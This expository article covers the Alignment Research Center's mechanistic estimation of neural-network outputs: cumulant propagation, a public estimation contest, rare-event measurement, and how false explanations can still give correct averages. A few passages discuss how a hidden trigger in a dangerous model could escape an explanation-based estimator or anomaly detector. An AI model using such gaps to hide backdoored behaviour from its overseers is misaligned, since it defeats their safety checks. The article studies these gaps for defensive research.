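The Alignment Research Center handles the overlaps by processing the half-spaces one at a time. The method maintains a polynomial that approximates the function equal to 1 inside all the half-spaces processed so far and 0 elsewhere. The polynomial starts as the constant 1. For each new half-space, the method multiplies the polynomial by the function that is 1 inside that half-space and 0 outside, then replaces the product with the closest polynomial of degree at most d, measured by mean squared difference. After the last half-space, it calculates the polynomial's average exactly.

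With two directions and d = 1, the calculation is short. Suppose the coordinates of x follow a standard bell curve. The closest polynomial for the first half-space is then 1/2 + (v₁·x)/√(2π), where v₁·x is positive on the side that v₁ points to. Multiplying this by the function for the second half-space and averaging gives

1/4 + (v₁·v₂)/(2π).

At 60 degrees, v₁·v₂ is 1/2, so the estimate is about 0.330. The true value is 0.333, and the presumption of independence gave 0.25.

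A higher degree gives a better approximation but takes longer. ARC uses the largest d for which nᵈ is at most 1/ε², which keeps the number of coefficients roughly within the number of runs that sampling would get. In 100 dimensions with a budget of 10,000 runs, d is 2 and the polynomial has 5,151 coefficients. Finding the closest polynomial by ordinary regression would take time of order 1/ε⁴, which is too slow. ARC reduced this to about 1/ε², apart from logarithmic factors, by writing the polynomials in terms of Hermite polynomials, a standard family.

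The same approach works for other averages of products of random functions, such as the fraction of variable assignments that satisfy a random 3-SAT formula. In its notes on these problems, the Alignment Research Center reports that its methods roughly match or beat sampling, up to logarithmic factors, except on the permanent of a random matrix of 0s and 1s, where they trail sampling by more. If the entries are 1 and −1 instead, matching sampling is trivial because all the terms of the permanent are uncorrelated.

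### Cumulant propagation through one layer

For networks with several layers, ARC uses cumulants, which are numbers that summarize a probability distribution. The first-order cumulants are the means, and the second-order ones are the variances and covariances. Higher-order cumulants measure relations among three or more quantities that the lower orders miss. To get the average of a product from cumulants, one goes through every way of dividing the factors into groups, multiplies the cumulants of the groups, and adds up the results. Writing κ for a cumulant,

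E[XY] = κ(X)κ(Y) + κ(X, Y).

For three quantities with mean 0, κ(X, Y, Z) is the average of XYZ. For a bell curve, all cumulants above the second order are 0. A fair coin with sides 1 and −1 has a fourth-order cumulant of E[X⁴] − 3·E[X²]² = −2, so its distribution is not a bell curve.

Cumulant propagation starts from the cumulants of the inputs. At each layer, it calculates how the weights change them, then estimates how an activation function such as ReLU changes them. It keeps only the cumulants up to some order K and returns the estimated mean at the last layer.

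A network with two neurons in its first layer is enough to show the steps for K = 2. Let x₁ and x₂ be independent inputs from a standard bell curve, and let

z₁ = x₁ and z₂ = 0.6x₁ + 0.8x₂.

Multiplying by the weights needs no approximation. Both z₁ and z₂ have mean 0 and variance 1, and their covariance is 0.6.

Next comes ReLU, which gives a₁ = ReLU(z₁) and a₂ = ReLU(z₂). The method treats z₁ and z₂ as following a joint bell curve, which is exactly true in the first layer but only approximately true later. It then calculates:

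- the mean of a₁ and of a₂, which is 1/√(2π), or about 0.399;
- the variance of each, which is 1/2 − 0.399², or about 0.341;
- their covariance, which it estimates as 0.6 × 1/2 × 1/2 = 0.15.

Each 1/2 in the last line is the average slope of ReLU, which is 0 for negative numbers and 1 for positive ones. The exact covariance is about 0.180, and 0.15 is the first term of a series for it. Keeping only the first term adds little error in a wide network, because the covariance of two different neurons is typically about 1/√n, where n is the width, and the later terms involve its square and higher powers.

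Suppose the network then outputs ReLU(a₁ − a₂). The estimated variance of a₁ − a₂ is 0.341 + 0.341 − 2 × 0.15, or about 0.38. A bell curve with mean 0 and that variance gives an average ReLU of about 0.25. Ignoring the covariance gives 0.33, and the true value is 0.18. Most of the remaining error arises because a₁ − a₂ does not follow a bell curve. It is 0 whenever z₁ and z₂ are both negative, which happens about 35 percent of the time.

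Each neuron that follows a 256-neuron layer adds up 256 such terms with random weights, and the distribution of this sum is close to a bell curve. The higher-order cumulants therefore get smaller as the width grows. Wu and colleagues prove, under conditions described below, that their method has a mean squared error of order 1/nᴷ.

To achieve this, Wu and colleagues needed two refinements. The first is to calculate variances exactly instead of with the shortcut used for covariances. In the example, the shortcut would have given a variance of 1 × 1/2 × 1/2 = 0.25 instead of 0.341. Variances don't shrink as the network gets wider, so this error wouldn't shrink either. The second, for odd K, is to track one extra number that summarizes the cumulants of the next order. For K = 1, this number is the sum of the variances. When they removed both refinements, the error stopped falling as the width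 increased, and the method could no longer compete with sampling.

### The theorem and the experiments

For a network of width n, sampling needs 1/ε² runs to reach a mean squared error of order ε², and each run takes about n² multiplications per layer, so the total time is of order n²/ε². Wu and colleagues prove that their best algorithm takes time of order n/ε², which is n times faster. For a width of 1,000 and a mean squared error of one in a million, their algorithm takes on the order of 10⁹ steps and sampling takes 10¹², ignoring constant factors.

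The theorem applies under these conditions:

- The weights are independent draws from a bell curve, and the error is an average over such draws, so there is no guarantee for any particular network.
- The number of layers stays fixed as the width grows.
- ε² is at most of order 1/n², and it shrinks no faster than some fixed power of 1/n.
- The activation functions are polynomials. ReLU isn't one, though Wu and colleagues believe that further work could extend the proof to general activation functions.

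Their experiments used ReLU networks up to 256 neurons wide, with 2 to 12 hidden layers. They measured cost in arithmetic operations. At width 256 with four hidden layers, their best algorithms beat sampling at budgets spanning seven orders of magnitude, and in some cases reached the same error with less than a hundredth of the operations. With two hidden layers, the advantage was about a factor of 1,000. Quasi-Monte Carlo sampling, which spreads inputs more evenly than random draws, improved on ordinary sampling by a factor of only 1 to 10.

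With eight hidden layers, the algorithms began to do worse than sampling when K reached 4. Wu and colleagues conjecture that the error grows as (L/n)ᴷ, where L is the number of layers, and their measurements roughly agree. At K = 4, doubling the depth would then multiply the error by 16, whereas sampling error does not grow with depth.

The comparison also depends on whether compute is measured in operations or running time. In running time, the algorithms still beat sampling on networks with two hidden layers, but their results were generally worse than in operation counts. The code spent most of its time on a small share of the operations, which it performed inefficiently. The counts also leave out redundant operations that a better program could avoid. Wu and colleagues expect more work on the code to bring the two measures much closer together.

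### A contest on deeper networks

In ARC's public contest, which it runs jointly with the platform AIcrowd, contestants submit a program that receives a random network's weights and estimates the average output of each neuron in the last layer. The program has a fixed budget of operations per network, and its score is

mean squared error × max(0.5, share of the budget used),

averaged over many networks, with lower scores being better. If a program exceeds the budget, the grader replaces its estimates with zeros. The final ranking uses new networks that the contestants have not seen.

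The contest allows any method, including sampling. In the first phase, with networks 256 neurons wide and 32 layers deep, the best methods tended to be variations of sampling, according to AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live*. When it announced the contest, the Alignment Research Center strongly expected the best possible algorithms to avoid sampling entirely.

For example, the program in one contestant's report, *Variance reduction beats closure refinement*, pairs each random input x with its opposite, −x, so that the inputs average exactly 0. It then adjusts the whole set so that the variances and covariances are also exactly right. This adjustment cut the mean squared error from 8.81 × 10⁻⁶ to 4.18 × 10⁻⁶. It takes less than one percent as many operations as running the network on the sample.

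For the second phase, which closed in October 2026, the organizers switched to networks 1,024 neurons wide and 16 layers deep to make methods like cumulant propagation more competitive. In both phases the budget was enough for about 65,000 ordinary runs, so plain sampling was as accurate as before relative to the variance of the output. But the ratio of depth to width fell by a factor of eight. If Wu and colleagues' conjecture is right, the smaller ratio would reduce the error of cumulant propagation by a factor of about 500 at K = 3.

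The change makes sense for a contest meant to improve cumulant methods, and the organizers were open about the reason. But it means the ranking of methods depends on the shape of the networks, which people choose. So far, the evidence favors cumulant propagation for wide, shallow networks and refined sampling for deep ones.

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) also offers prizes of $10,000 and $20,000 that do not depend on the score alone. Under its *Algorithmic contribution prize guidelines*, ARC awards them at its discretion to the method that most improves its understanding of the problem. It prefers mechanistic methods and is less interested in those that rely heavily on sampling or finely tuned constants.

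### Reference values and rare events

The large samples that stand in for the true value in these experiments add their own error to every score. If such a sample has R runs, the measured squared error of an estimate is on average

true squared error + variance of the output / R.

R is a billion in the contest. In Wu and colleagues' main experiments it is 2³⁴, so the second term is about 6 × 10⁻¹¹ of the variance. An error much smaller than that would be impossible to measure.

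For a rare event, what matters is the size of the error relative to the probability. An event with probability p occurs about pR times in R runs, and the typical relative error of its measured frequency is 1/√(pR). For R = 2³⁴ this gives:

| Probability | Expected occurrences | Typical relative error |
|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁶ | 17,180 | 0.8% |
| 10⁻⁸ | 172 | 8% |
| 10⁻¹⁰ | 1.7 | 76% |
| 10⁻¹² | 0.017 | over 100% |

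A sample of this size can therefore test estimates only for events common enough to occur in it many times. For rarer events, one could test an estimator on a circuit designed to have a known tiny probability, or assume that a method that works at 10⁻⁶ also works at 10⁻¹², but neither would show directly that the method works on an actual network.

Importance sampling did best in Wu and Hilton's 2024 tests on small language models, but it still requires running the model on samples. *Low probability estimation*, a talk about this research, describes how the team then turned to theoretical work on simpler networks with random weights.

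In 2026 Wu and colleagues tested cumulant propagation on rare events in networks of this simpler kind. They used networks of width 256 and replaced the final ReLU with a function that returns 1 if its input is above 3 and 0 otherwise, so the expected output is a small probability. With K = 3, the method used about as many operations as 5,695 random runs. Plain sampling with that many runs is worse than guessing zero once the probability falls below about 1 in 5,700. Cumulant propagation still had a relative error below 30 percent at probabilities a hundred times smaller, around two in a million. It beat every other method they tested until the probabilities were nearly 10,000 times smaller than that threshold. For even rarer events, no method did much better than guessing zero.

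Two of the other methods used a sample to estimate the distribution of the last layer's inputs and then extrapolated into its tail. One assumed a bell curve, and the other also used the third-order cumulant. Adding it helped, and calculating it from the weights worked better than estimating it from samples. But Wu and colleagues did not include importance sampling, which won in 2024, so the experiment does not show whether cumulant propagation would beat it.

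They also tested whether such estimates could be used to train a network. A "student" network of width 8 learned to imitate a random "teacher" network of width 16. One version of the training reduced a mechanistic estimate of the average squared difference between their outputs. The other used ordinary training on random samples, with about the same number of operations per step. The mechanistic version worked well but was slightly less efficient. One possible reason is that sampling errors vary from step to step and partly cancel out, while a mechanistic estimate can be wrong in the same direction every time. Another possible reason is that the student stops being a random network once training begins.

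### Trained networks

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) compares its plan to a proof by induction. Random networks are the base case, because every network has random weights before training. For the inductive step, ARC wants to update the explanation with each step of training, so that it always identifies the higher-order relations that matter. One idea is to describe the trained weights as a random draw from a more structured distribution, so that methods for random networks would apply again.

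The 2025 announcement from the Alignment Research Center (ARC) comes closest to a result for trained networks in the case of a single, very wide hidden layer. The first layer of weights is random, and only the second is trained. The second-layer weights could be anything, so the high-order cumulants may be the largest and can't safely be dropped. ARC instead approximates the value before the final activation function by a polynomial in the inputs. The explanation supplies the polynomial's coefficients, and the cumulants of that value are then infinite sums of products of these coefficients. ARC believed it could learn the coefficients while the network trained, but had only partly worked out how to compute the sums quickly enough.

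Fully trained networks are hard to explain even when they are tiny. *AlgZoo* (Hilton, 2026) presents a collection of networks with between 8 and 1,408 parameters, trained on simple algorithmic tasks. The largest one that ARC believes it more or less fully understands has 32 parameters. The next largest that ARC studied in depth has 432, and ARC does not fully understand it. By comparison, the random networks in the second phase of the contest have 16.8 million parameters. An estimator for a random network can rely on the typical behavior of random weights, but an estimator for a trained network has to account for whatever training has put in the weights.

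In June 2026 Winer conceded that ARC did not yet fully understand any nontrivial problem in which an explanation has to identify structure. He wrote that good examples on simple models would be a huge win and continued failure "a huge red flag". The results Hilton and colleagues announced in December concern random problems and a few worst-case ones. One worst-case result, on the covariance of the output of a chain of linear operations, holds for any linear operations. It would therefore cover trained weights, but only in a network without activation functions, which ordinary networks depend on.

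Nobody has a formula for the distribution of real inputs, such as the questions people ask a chatbot. Winer proposes learning that distribution from samples while still analyzing the model mechanistically. He reasons that training may have shaped the model to look good to its developers, but no similar process has shaped the data to mislead them.

This can also be more accurate than averaging the outputs directly. Suppose the inputs are normally distributed with variance 1 and an unknown mean m, and we want the average of x². Averaging x² over T samples gives a mean squared error of (4m² + 2)/T. Estimating m from the samples, squaring the estimate and adding 1 gives an error of about 4m²/T for large T. If m is 1, the second method's error is a third smaller. Winer thinks such gains are possible in far more complicated cases, but as of June 2026 ARC had spent little time on them.

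In *Returning to ARC*, the center's new executive director separates the program into two bets. The first is that every computational phenomenon has a good explanation, which the director considers very likely. The second, which the director gives less than an even chance, is that finding an explanation is not much harder than finding the phenomenon, for example by training a network. The director sees about a 10 percent chance that ARC will achieve its most ambitious goals before AI systems make its work obsolete, and thinks that if the program is going to fail, there is a significant chance of finding out within 6 to 12 months.

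## Right numbers from wrong or empty explanations

An estimate can be exactly right even when the explanation behind it is false or there is no explanation. This counts against the fourth premise, that the explanation that leads to a better score is the better one.

Sampling is the simplest case. Suppose a circuit returns 1 on each of 1,000 randomly chosen inputs. Christiano and colleagues grant that this is stronger evidence for an average near 1 than a heuristic argument would be, because no overlooked relation inside the circuit can undermine it. But the samples don't show why the circuit returns 1. They contrast this with a short proof that the circuit always returns 1, which would show which properties of the circuit matter, and so which parts someone could change without affecting the result. Sampling also gives the same estimate for a circuit scrambled beyond recognition, whereas finding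 a proof would require unscrambling it first.

They think an uncertain argument could explain as well as a proof, because they don't think certainty is what makes a proof explanatory. For example, if there are infinitely many twin primes, they think the reason is probably the simple argument from the density of primes rather than some further, undiscovered fact.

Banning randomness would not exclude sampling, because a program can replace the random inputs with f(0), f(1), f(2) and so on, where f is a fixed function with random-looking values. Computer scientists strongly believe that suitable functions exist and that the resulting averages are just as accurate. Such a program reveals no more about the circuit than random sampling does.

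*Kerdock/MUB Spherical Cubature for White-Box Activation Estimation* (skye_nygaard, 2026) describes a similar method that did well in ARC's public contest. It runs every network on the same fixed inputs, which form a 5-design, a set of points on a sphere over which any polynomial of degree five or less has the same average as over the whole sphere. The entry scored 4.2 times better than the contest's reference value for random sampling. The method chooses its inputs using a general fact about polynomials and nothing about the particular network, so an estimator can clearly beat random sampling without explaining the network.

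### Deductive and inductive estimates

Christiano and colleagues call sampling inductive and the estimates they want deductive. A circuit's definition determines its structure, which determines its outputs, and a deductive estimate follows that order. Sampling works backward from some of the outputs. It assumes that something in the circuit makes them mostly 1 and predicts that the rest will be similar, without identifying the cause. Christiano and colleagues expect realistic reasoning to need both directions, but they concentrate on deduction because it seems simpler and because they believe researchers have done less to formalize it.

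The two kinds of estimator treat test runs very differently. In an example from the Alignment Research Center, a simple argument suggests that a network with n-bit inputs has an average output of 0. The estimator then runs the network on a hundred inputs and gets 1 every time. A sampling estimator would return 1. A mechanistic estimator should return

100/2ⁿ.

The runs determine a hundred of the 2ⁿ outputs. The argument doesn't connect those outputs to the others, so the others still count as 0. For n = 100, the estimate is about 8 × 10⁻²⁹.

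If the network in fact always returns 1, sampling is exactly right and the mechanistic estimate is off by almost 1. ARC accepts this because it believes a network that always returns 1 has a short explanation for doing so, and it wants the estimator to be unable to return 1 without that explanation. This restriction is useful because a sampling estimator scores equally well with a good explanation, a bad one or none, so its score is no evidence about the explanation. An estimator that can't generalize from its runs has to get the missing information elsewhere, most obviously from the explanation.

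Michael Winer of the Alignment Research Center gives an example in which a sampling estimator and a mechanistic estimator check the same numbers. Each number below 2³⁰ is assigned +1 if it has an even number of prime factors and −1 if it has an odd number, and the task is to estimate the average. If 510 of 1,000 randomly chosen numbers get +1 and 490 get −1, the total is 20. Sampling divides 20 by 1,000 and returns 0.02. A mechanistic estimator can presume that the values average 0 and are unrelated to each other, so it divides 20 by 2³⁰ and returns about 0.00000002. Mathematicians have proved that the average tends to 0 as the range grows, so the mechanistic estimate is much better here. Winer allows both estimators to choose numbers at random. He objects only to the assumption that the unchecked numbers resemble the checked ones.

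### Stating the answer and checking every case

An explanation can also simply contain the answer. For the three-bit circuit, it could consist of the number 1/4, which the estimator would then return. The estimate would be exact and require no sampling, but the explanation would contain nothing about the gates.

ARC's fix of averaging over contexts works only if there are many contexts. If the context is one bit, an explanation could still list both answers, but with a hundred bits it would have to list about 10³⁰ answers.

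The Alignment Research Center (ARC) accepts something close to a stated answer in one situation. Suppose a training algorithm tries random weights until it finds some that happen to give an unusually high average output. An algorithm that tracks this search can record the coincidence, but it can't give a short reason that the estimator could check. ARC lets the estimator accept the coincidence without checking it. A check would multiply the time the estimator needs by a factor as large as the description of the weights, which ARC doesn't expect to be practical. ARC tries to limit these unchecked claims to coincidences that the training process selected for, and the estimator has to find any others by running cases.

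Checking every possible input also gives the right number. Christiano and colleagues regard a full check as a valid deductive argument and even as an explanation, but a bad one. They suggest, as a rough measure of an explanation π of a fact φ,

log Ẽ(φ, π) − |π|,

where Ẽ(φ, π) is the estimated probability of φ given the explanation, and |π| is the explanation's length. The first term measures how surprising the fact still is, and the second treats every step of the explanation as a further surprise.

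Suppose a circuit with ten input bits returns 1 on all 1,024 inputs. If we treat its outputs as fair coin flips, the probability of this is 2⁻¹⁰²⁴. An explanation's score is the base-2 logarithm of the probability it gives this result, minus its number of steps. Having no explanation therefore scores −1,024. Checking every input raises the probability to 1 but takes 1,024 steps, so it also scores −1,024. Each step lowers the score by as much as one unexplained output does. A forty-step argument showing that the circuit always returns 1 would score −40.

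The authors don't believe this exact formula, since some steps are much more surprising than others. But it distinguishes the full check from the short argument, which squared error cannot do because both give exactly the right average. Hilton lists "surprise accounting" as one of two ways ARC grades mechanistic estimates. The other is squared error for a given amount of computation.

### False explanations of the three-bit circuit

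So far the explanations have been missing or unhelpful. An explanation can also be false and give the right number. The circuit

C = (z1 AND z2) XOR (z2 AND z3)

returns 1 when z2 is 1 and exactly one of z1 and z3 is 1. Suppose someone proposes the explanation "the output is z1 AND z3". Two independent fair bits are both 1 a quarter of the time, so this gives an expected output of 1/4, which is exactly right. But the explanation is wrong on four of the eight inputs. It gives 1 on the two inputs where z1 and z3 are both 1, and C returns 0 there. It gives 0 on the two inputs where C returns 1.

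We can apply ARC's repair with z2 as the context. The output's true average over the other two bits is 0 when z2 is 0 and 1/2 when z2 is 1. The explanation doesn't include z2, so its estimate is 1/4 in both contexts. It is off by 1/4 each time, so the mean squared error is 1/16. The output's variance is 0 when z2 is 0 and 1/4 when z2 is 1, for an average of 1/8.

Under the principle, the mean squared error for a budget of N runs may be at most the average variance divided by N. Here the limit is 1/(8N), which is 1/16 for N = 2 and 1/24 for N = 3, so the false explanation passes at a budget of two runs and fails at any larger budget.

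Another false explanation, "the output is z1 AND z2", passes this test at every budget. It gives an expected output of 0 when z2 is 0 and 1/2 when z2 is 1, so it has no error in either context. But it is wrong on the two inputs where z2 and z3 are both 1, because C returns the opposite of z1 there and the explanation gives z1.

Holding both z1 and z2 fixed exposes the mistake. If both are 1, the true average over z3 is 1/2, but the explanation gives 1. If z1 is 0 and z2 is 1, the true average is again 1/2, but the explanation gives 0. The table shows the mean squared error of both false explanations for every choice of context.

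| Bits held fixed | Average variance of C | Error of "z1 AND z3" | Error of "z1 AND z2" |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 3/16 | 0 | 0 |
| z1 | 3/16 | 1/16 | 1/16 |
| z2 | 1/8 | 1/16 | 0 |
| z3 | 3/16 | 1/16 | 0 |
| z1 and z2 | 1/8 | 1/8 | 1/8 |
| z1 and z3 | 1/8 | 3/8 | 1/8 |
| z2 and z3 | 1/8 | 1/8 | 0 |
| all three | 0 | 1/2 | 1/4 |

A larger context is not always a better test. The explanation "the output is z1 AND z2" has no error when z2 and z3 are fixed, but it has an error when only z1 is fixed. Fixing both z1 and z2 also reveals an error in this explanation, but not in the mirror-image explanation, "the output is z2 AND z3", which gives the right average for all four settings of z1 and z2.

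With all three bits fixed, both false explanations fail at every budget, because the variance is 0 and the principle allows no error. But there is also nothing left to average, so the estimator can run the circuit once on the given bits, return the result, and pass without using any explanation.

### Too little context or too much

This makes the score hard to use for judging explanations, because false explanations can pass if too little of the input is fixed, and no explanation is needed if all of it is fixed.

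The three-bit circuit may have no budget large enough to reject a wrong explanation but small enough that the estimator still needs an explanation. With z1 and z2 fixed, "the output is z1 AND z2" passes at a budget of one run and fails at two. But two runs are also enough to try both values of z3 and get the exact average without an explanation.

Larger computations leave a wider gap between the budget that can expose a false explanation and the budget needed for a full check. If a hundred bits remain to average over, a full check takes 2¹⁰⁰ runs, while a false explanation with a moderate error might fail at a budget of a few thousand. The limit on running time then prevents the estimator from checking everything. The score is most informative about explanations at intermediate budgets, since a large enough budget permits a full check and a very small one permits crude explanations.

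The limit on the explanation's length also helps, as long as there are too many contexts to list. The Alignment Research Center imposes this limit partly so that the explanation can keep up with the weights during training. The Center also argues that an object with much more structure than its description could hold would be an "outrageous coincidence".

Short explanations can still be uninformative. Someone could train a second network on sampled averages to predict the average output from the context. This network could be small, fast and accurate on many contexts without giving any reason for its answers. Its error would probably stop falling at some point, but the principle requires smaller errors at larger budgets, so the network would eventually fail unless the estimator also took samples. Christiano and colleagues write about a similar case, in which a network trained to predict whether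 mathematical statements are true might become a good heuristic estimator, but they want to understand what such a network learns.

A better reply to the dilemma is to ask many different questions. Of the 256 functions from three bits to one bit, 28 have an average of 1/4. Only 6 of these also have the right average for each value of z2, and only 4 have the right average for each setting of z1 and z2. If we also require the right average for each setting of z1 and z3, only C remains. The questions in these last two sets still leave one bit to average over. A single test can include both sets, because the context can specify which bits to fix as well as their values.

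However, ARC's condition averages the error over random contexts, so it can miss a mistake about a rare context. Suppose the context is a 20-bit code. The network always returns 1 for one special code, and returns 0 and 1 equally often for every other code. An explanation that omits the special code estimates 1/2 for every code. Its squared error is 1/4 for the special code and 0 for all others, so the mean squared error is 1/4 × 2⁻²⁰. The average variance is about 1/4, so the explanation passes at every budget up to about a million runs. Sampling with the special code fixed would reveal the behavior after a few runs.

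A hidden trigger in a dangerous model could look just like this special code. The Alignment Research Center proposes to search for the distribution of inputs that makes a catastrophe most likely, while training the model to make catastrophes less likely on that distribution. A successful search would give the special code much more weight. But if the search relies on estimates from an explanation that omits the code, those estimates won't lead the search to it.

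### What "mechanistic" means

Sampling satisfies the limits on length, time and error without explaining anything, no matter how many questions one asks. Only the third condition, that the estimator be mechanistic, excludes it, and "mechanistic" is left undefined.

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) and its partners have offered several informal tests. ARC suggested in 2025 that an estimate is roughly deductive if it avoids random and pseudorandom sampling, but warned that this is not entirely correct. AIcrowd's *problem setup*, a guide for contestants, describes mechanistic estimation as using mathematical properties of a network "instead of running forward passes" (running the network on inputs). Winer's 2026 version for ARC is never to assume that unobserved behavior resembles observed behavior. He applies this rule to every part of a network as well as to the whole. For example, if two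 neurons are correlated on a hundred samples, the estimator may not assume that they are correlated in general.

These tests disagree about several of the methods described so far.

| Method | No random or pseudorandom inputs | No runs at all | No generalizing from runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random sampling | no | no | no |
| The same fixed inputs for every network | yes | no | no |
| Running all settings of the only ten bits that matter | yes | no | yes |
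| Winer's random numbers, with the total divided by 2³⁰ | no | no | yes |
| Cumulant propagation | yes | yes | yes |
| Returning a number written in the explanation | yes | yes | yes |

ARC's researchers accept the third, fourth and fifth methods as mechanistic, so Winer's test matches their judgments best. But taken literally, it also accepts the last method. ARC relies on contexts rather than the word "mechanistic" to exclude stated answers. The third condition also covers only the estimator, not the algorithm that writes the explanation. That algorithm could take samples during training and record the results. Winer's rule seems meant to forbid this, but its formal statement does not.

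A mechanistic estimator is hard to define formally, partly because the same program can be mechanistic or not, depending on what justifies it. Suppose an explanation shows that a network's output doesn't depend on its input. One run then determines the average, and a mechanistic estimator should return the result of that run. Without the explanation, an estimator that carried out the same steps would be sampling once, so a definition based only on the steps can't distinguish the two.

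Winer also suggests breaking a frightening object into pieces that cannot jointly produce a deception. Each piece should be simple, and the pieces should be uncorrelated as far as a well-informed but computationally limited observer can tell. Single neurons are simple enough, but they depend on one another, so analyzing them one at a time would miss a deception that arises from their interactions. He thinks this property is probably much weaker than the rule about unseen behavior, and deciding what such an observer could tell again requires judgment.

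The summary of the talk *Low probability estimation* suggests that the matching sampling principle could formally define mechanistic interpretability, the study of how networks work inside. But the principle uses the word "mechanistic" without defining it, and sampling meets the principle's other requirements. Requiring an estimator to beat sampling would not be enough either, because the contest entry with fixed inputs did that. *Variance reduction beats closure refinement* also reports that a method that only adjusts its samples scored 2.2 times better than the contest's reference.

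A mechanistic estimate can still be poor. Hilton gives the example of a model that has to choose among ten numbers. Before any analysis, one might estimate that it is right 10 percent of the time. Hilton counts this as a mechanistic estimate, though a very crude one. Both requirements are therefore necessary. The guess of 10 percent has a large squared error if the model is usually right, and the mechanistic requirement excludes sampling, which can have a low squared error.

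The Alignment Research Center says its researchers' opinions about what counts as mechanistic are strong enough to guide their work. This brings back some of the reliance on intuition that the true value was supposed to remove. Intuition has a narrower role than in research on default logic, where people used it to judge the answer to every story. Here researchers use it to judge the method, and they still measure the method's error against the true value. But the true value cannot settle a disagreement about whether a method is mechanistic, because an estimate of 1/4 is equally correct either way.

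### Whether an undetected false explanation does harm

One could reply that none of this matters if the numbers are right. The Alignment Research Center doesn't expect people to read its explanations. They would be written in a formal language, and only the estimator would use them. They might be as long and as incomprehensible as the network itself. Someone who only wants the average of C over fair bits can use "the output is z1 AND z2" as well as a correct description, because both give the same average.

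A wrong explanation can give wrong estimates when people apply it to a different input distribution. If each bit is 1 with probability 0.9, the average of C is 0.162, but the explanation "the output is z1 AND z2" gives 0.81, five times the true value. Inputs can change like this after a model's release, and an underestimate would hide a danger.

Using a false explanation to change the program can be worse. Suppose that an output of 1 is a catastrophe, and an engineer who believes the false explanation sets z1 permanently to 0. The explanation now gives a catastrophe rate of zero, but the circuit still returns 1 whenever z2 and z3 are both 1, which is a quarter of the time, as often as before. Training against an estimate carries the same risk, because it changes the model in whatever way lowers the estimate. An explanation that was accurate before training could lead to a change that doesn't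 lower the true rate. Updating the explanation at every step, as ARC plans to do, would help only if the update corrected the mistake.

Detecting anomalies also requires more than a correct average. The Alignment Research Center sketches a version in which training would penalize any input on which the model either causes a catastrophe or appears safe for an unusual reason. This requires identifying the reason for the output on each input. The explanation "the output is z1 AND z2" gives the wrong output for two of the eight inputs, and its errors cancel only in the average. A detector that relied on it could raise a false alarm on one input and miss a real problem on another.

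So a false explanation is harmless only for the uses that the tests cover. Changing the distribution or fixing z1 exposes the mistake in "the output is z1 AND z2", so the tests could include such cases. Testing every input would rule out every explanation that gets any output wrong.

Explanations that match a circuit's outputs on every input can still disagree about its interior. "The output is z2 AND (z1 XOR z3)" is correct on all eight inputs, but it describes a circuit with one AND gate, while C has two. No test of outputs can tell these circuits apart while both work normally. But if the first AND gate in C breaks and always returns 0, the output becomes z2 AND z3. The shorter description has no such gate, so it can't be used to predict what happens when the gate breaks. This is a defect only if the explanation is supposed to cover the mechanism that produces the outputs as well as the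 outputs themselves.

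## Experiments on choosing between explanations that fit equally well

If a network has few enough possible inputs that researchers can run it on all of them, they can count the explanations that match its outputs perfectly and check whether other tests distinguish them.

### Thousands of explanations of XOR

Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, did this for networks that compute logic gates. Their main example takes two bits, a and b, passes them through two hidden layers of three neurons each, and outputs a XOR b. It is right on all four inputs, so the only question is how it computes XOR.

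In these experiments, an explanation consists of an algorithm and a location. The algorithm could be (a OR b) AND NOT (a AND b), and the location specifies which neurons hold the value of each step. Two explanations are incompatible if they propose different algorithms for the same behavior or place the same algorithm in different neurons.

Some researchers first search for a subnetwork, which they call a circuit, that still gives the right outputs when everything else is removed. They then interpret each neuron in the circuit as a logic gate, matching the neuron's low and high values to the gate's 0s and 1s.

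Others start from the algorithm and test it by copying values from one run into another. Suppose one neuron is supposed to hold a AND b. On the input 0, 1 the network outputs 1. If we replace that neuron's value with its value on the input 1, 1, where a AND b is 1, the output should change to 0 according to the algorithm above. The explanation passes if the network and the algorithm agree for every step and every pair of inputs.

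Méloux and colleagues found 85 subnetworks that compute XOR perfectly, with an average of 536 valid interpretations each, or 45,543 in total. When they started from the algorithm instead, they tried only two formulas, and both fit the network, in 159 ways altogether. If each input bit is equally likely to be 0 or 1, all of these explanations give an expected output of 1/2, so the expected output cannot distinguish between them.

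Another XOR network in the paper's appendix helps show why there are so many. It has 59 working subnetworks, with 114,230 interpretations. Two of these interpretations agree about every neuron except the last, which receives two values, p and q. In the first, the output is NOT p, and in the second it is q AND NOT p. They differ only when p and q are both 0, which doesn't happen on any of the four inputs. But copying p from a run on (0, 1) into a run on (1, 1) makes both 0. The first interpretation then predicts an output of 1 and the second predicts 0, so at most one can be right.

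Méloux and colleagues used the copying test on 56 formulas for XOR in the same network. Four passed, with 12 possible locations in total. Six of these duplicate the other six, with the formula written differently. For example, NOT ((a AND b) OR NOT (a OR b)) is another way of writing the formula above and uses the same neurons. The remaining six differ in which of two neurons holds a OR b, and in whether the network takes a redundant extra step.

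Larger networks had more explanations. When the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number rose from 38 to 910,000 in searches that start from the location, and from 8 to 3,700 in searches that start from the algorithm. The figures for the search from the location are undercounts because it skipped the largest subnetworks. Fewer than 2 percent of the networks had exactly one valid explanation in the search from the algorithm, and none did in the search from the location.

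Many explanations still fit equally well under harder training conditions. Networks that computed several gates at once had fewer explanations, but the number showed no clear further drop after four gates. Adding noise to the inputs during training cut the average number of working subnetworks from 52 to 29, yet raised the total number of interpretations from 107,000 to 285,000. In a larger network that distinguishes handwritten 0s from 1s, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 working subnetworks.

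Neither simplicity nor sparsity singled out one explanation in these experiments. Méloux and colleagues also doubt that an explanation should be rejected in favor of a completely different one just because it uses one more neuron. They suggest either accepting several explanations, as long as each helps predict and control the network, or requiring an explanation to account for the parts of the network it leaves out. They concede that large language models may not have this problem, but think that anyone who believes this should show why the problem would disappear.

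### Different circuits in language models

Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, looked for similar ambiguity in five Pythia language models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters. The models had to copy a token from earlier in the prompt, so the right answer after A B C D … A B C is D. A search program removed internal connections that had little effect on the output and kept the rest as a circuit. The researchers ran it three times on each model in each of five conditions, which differed in how common the tokens were in the training data. This gave 75 circuits.

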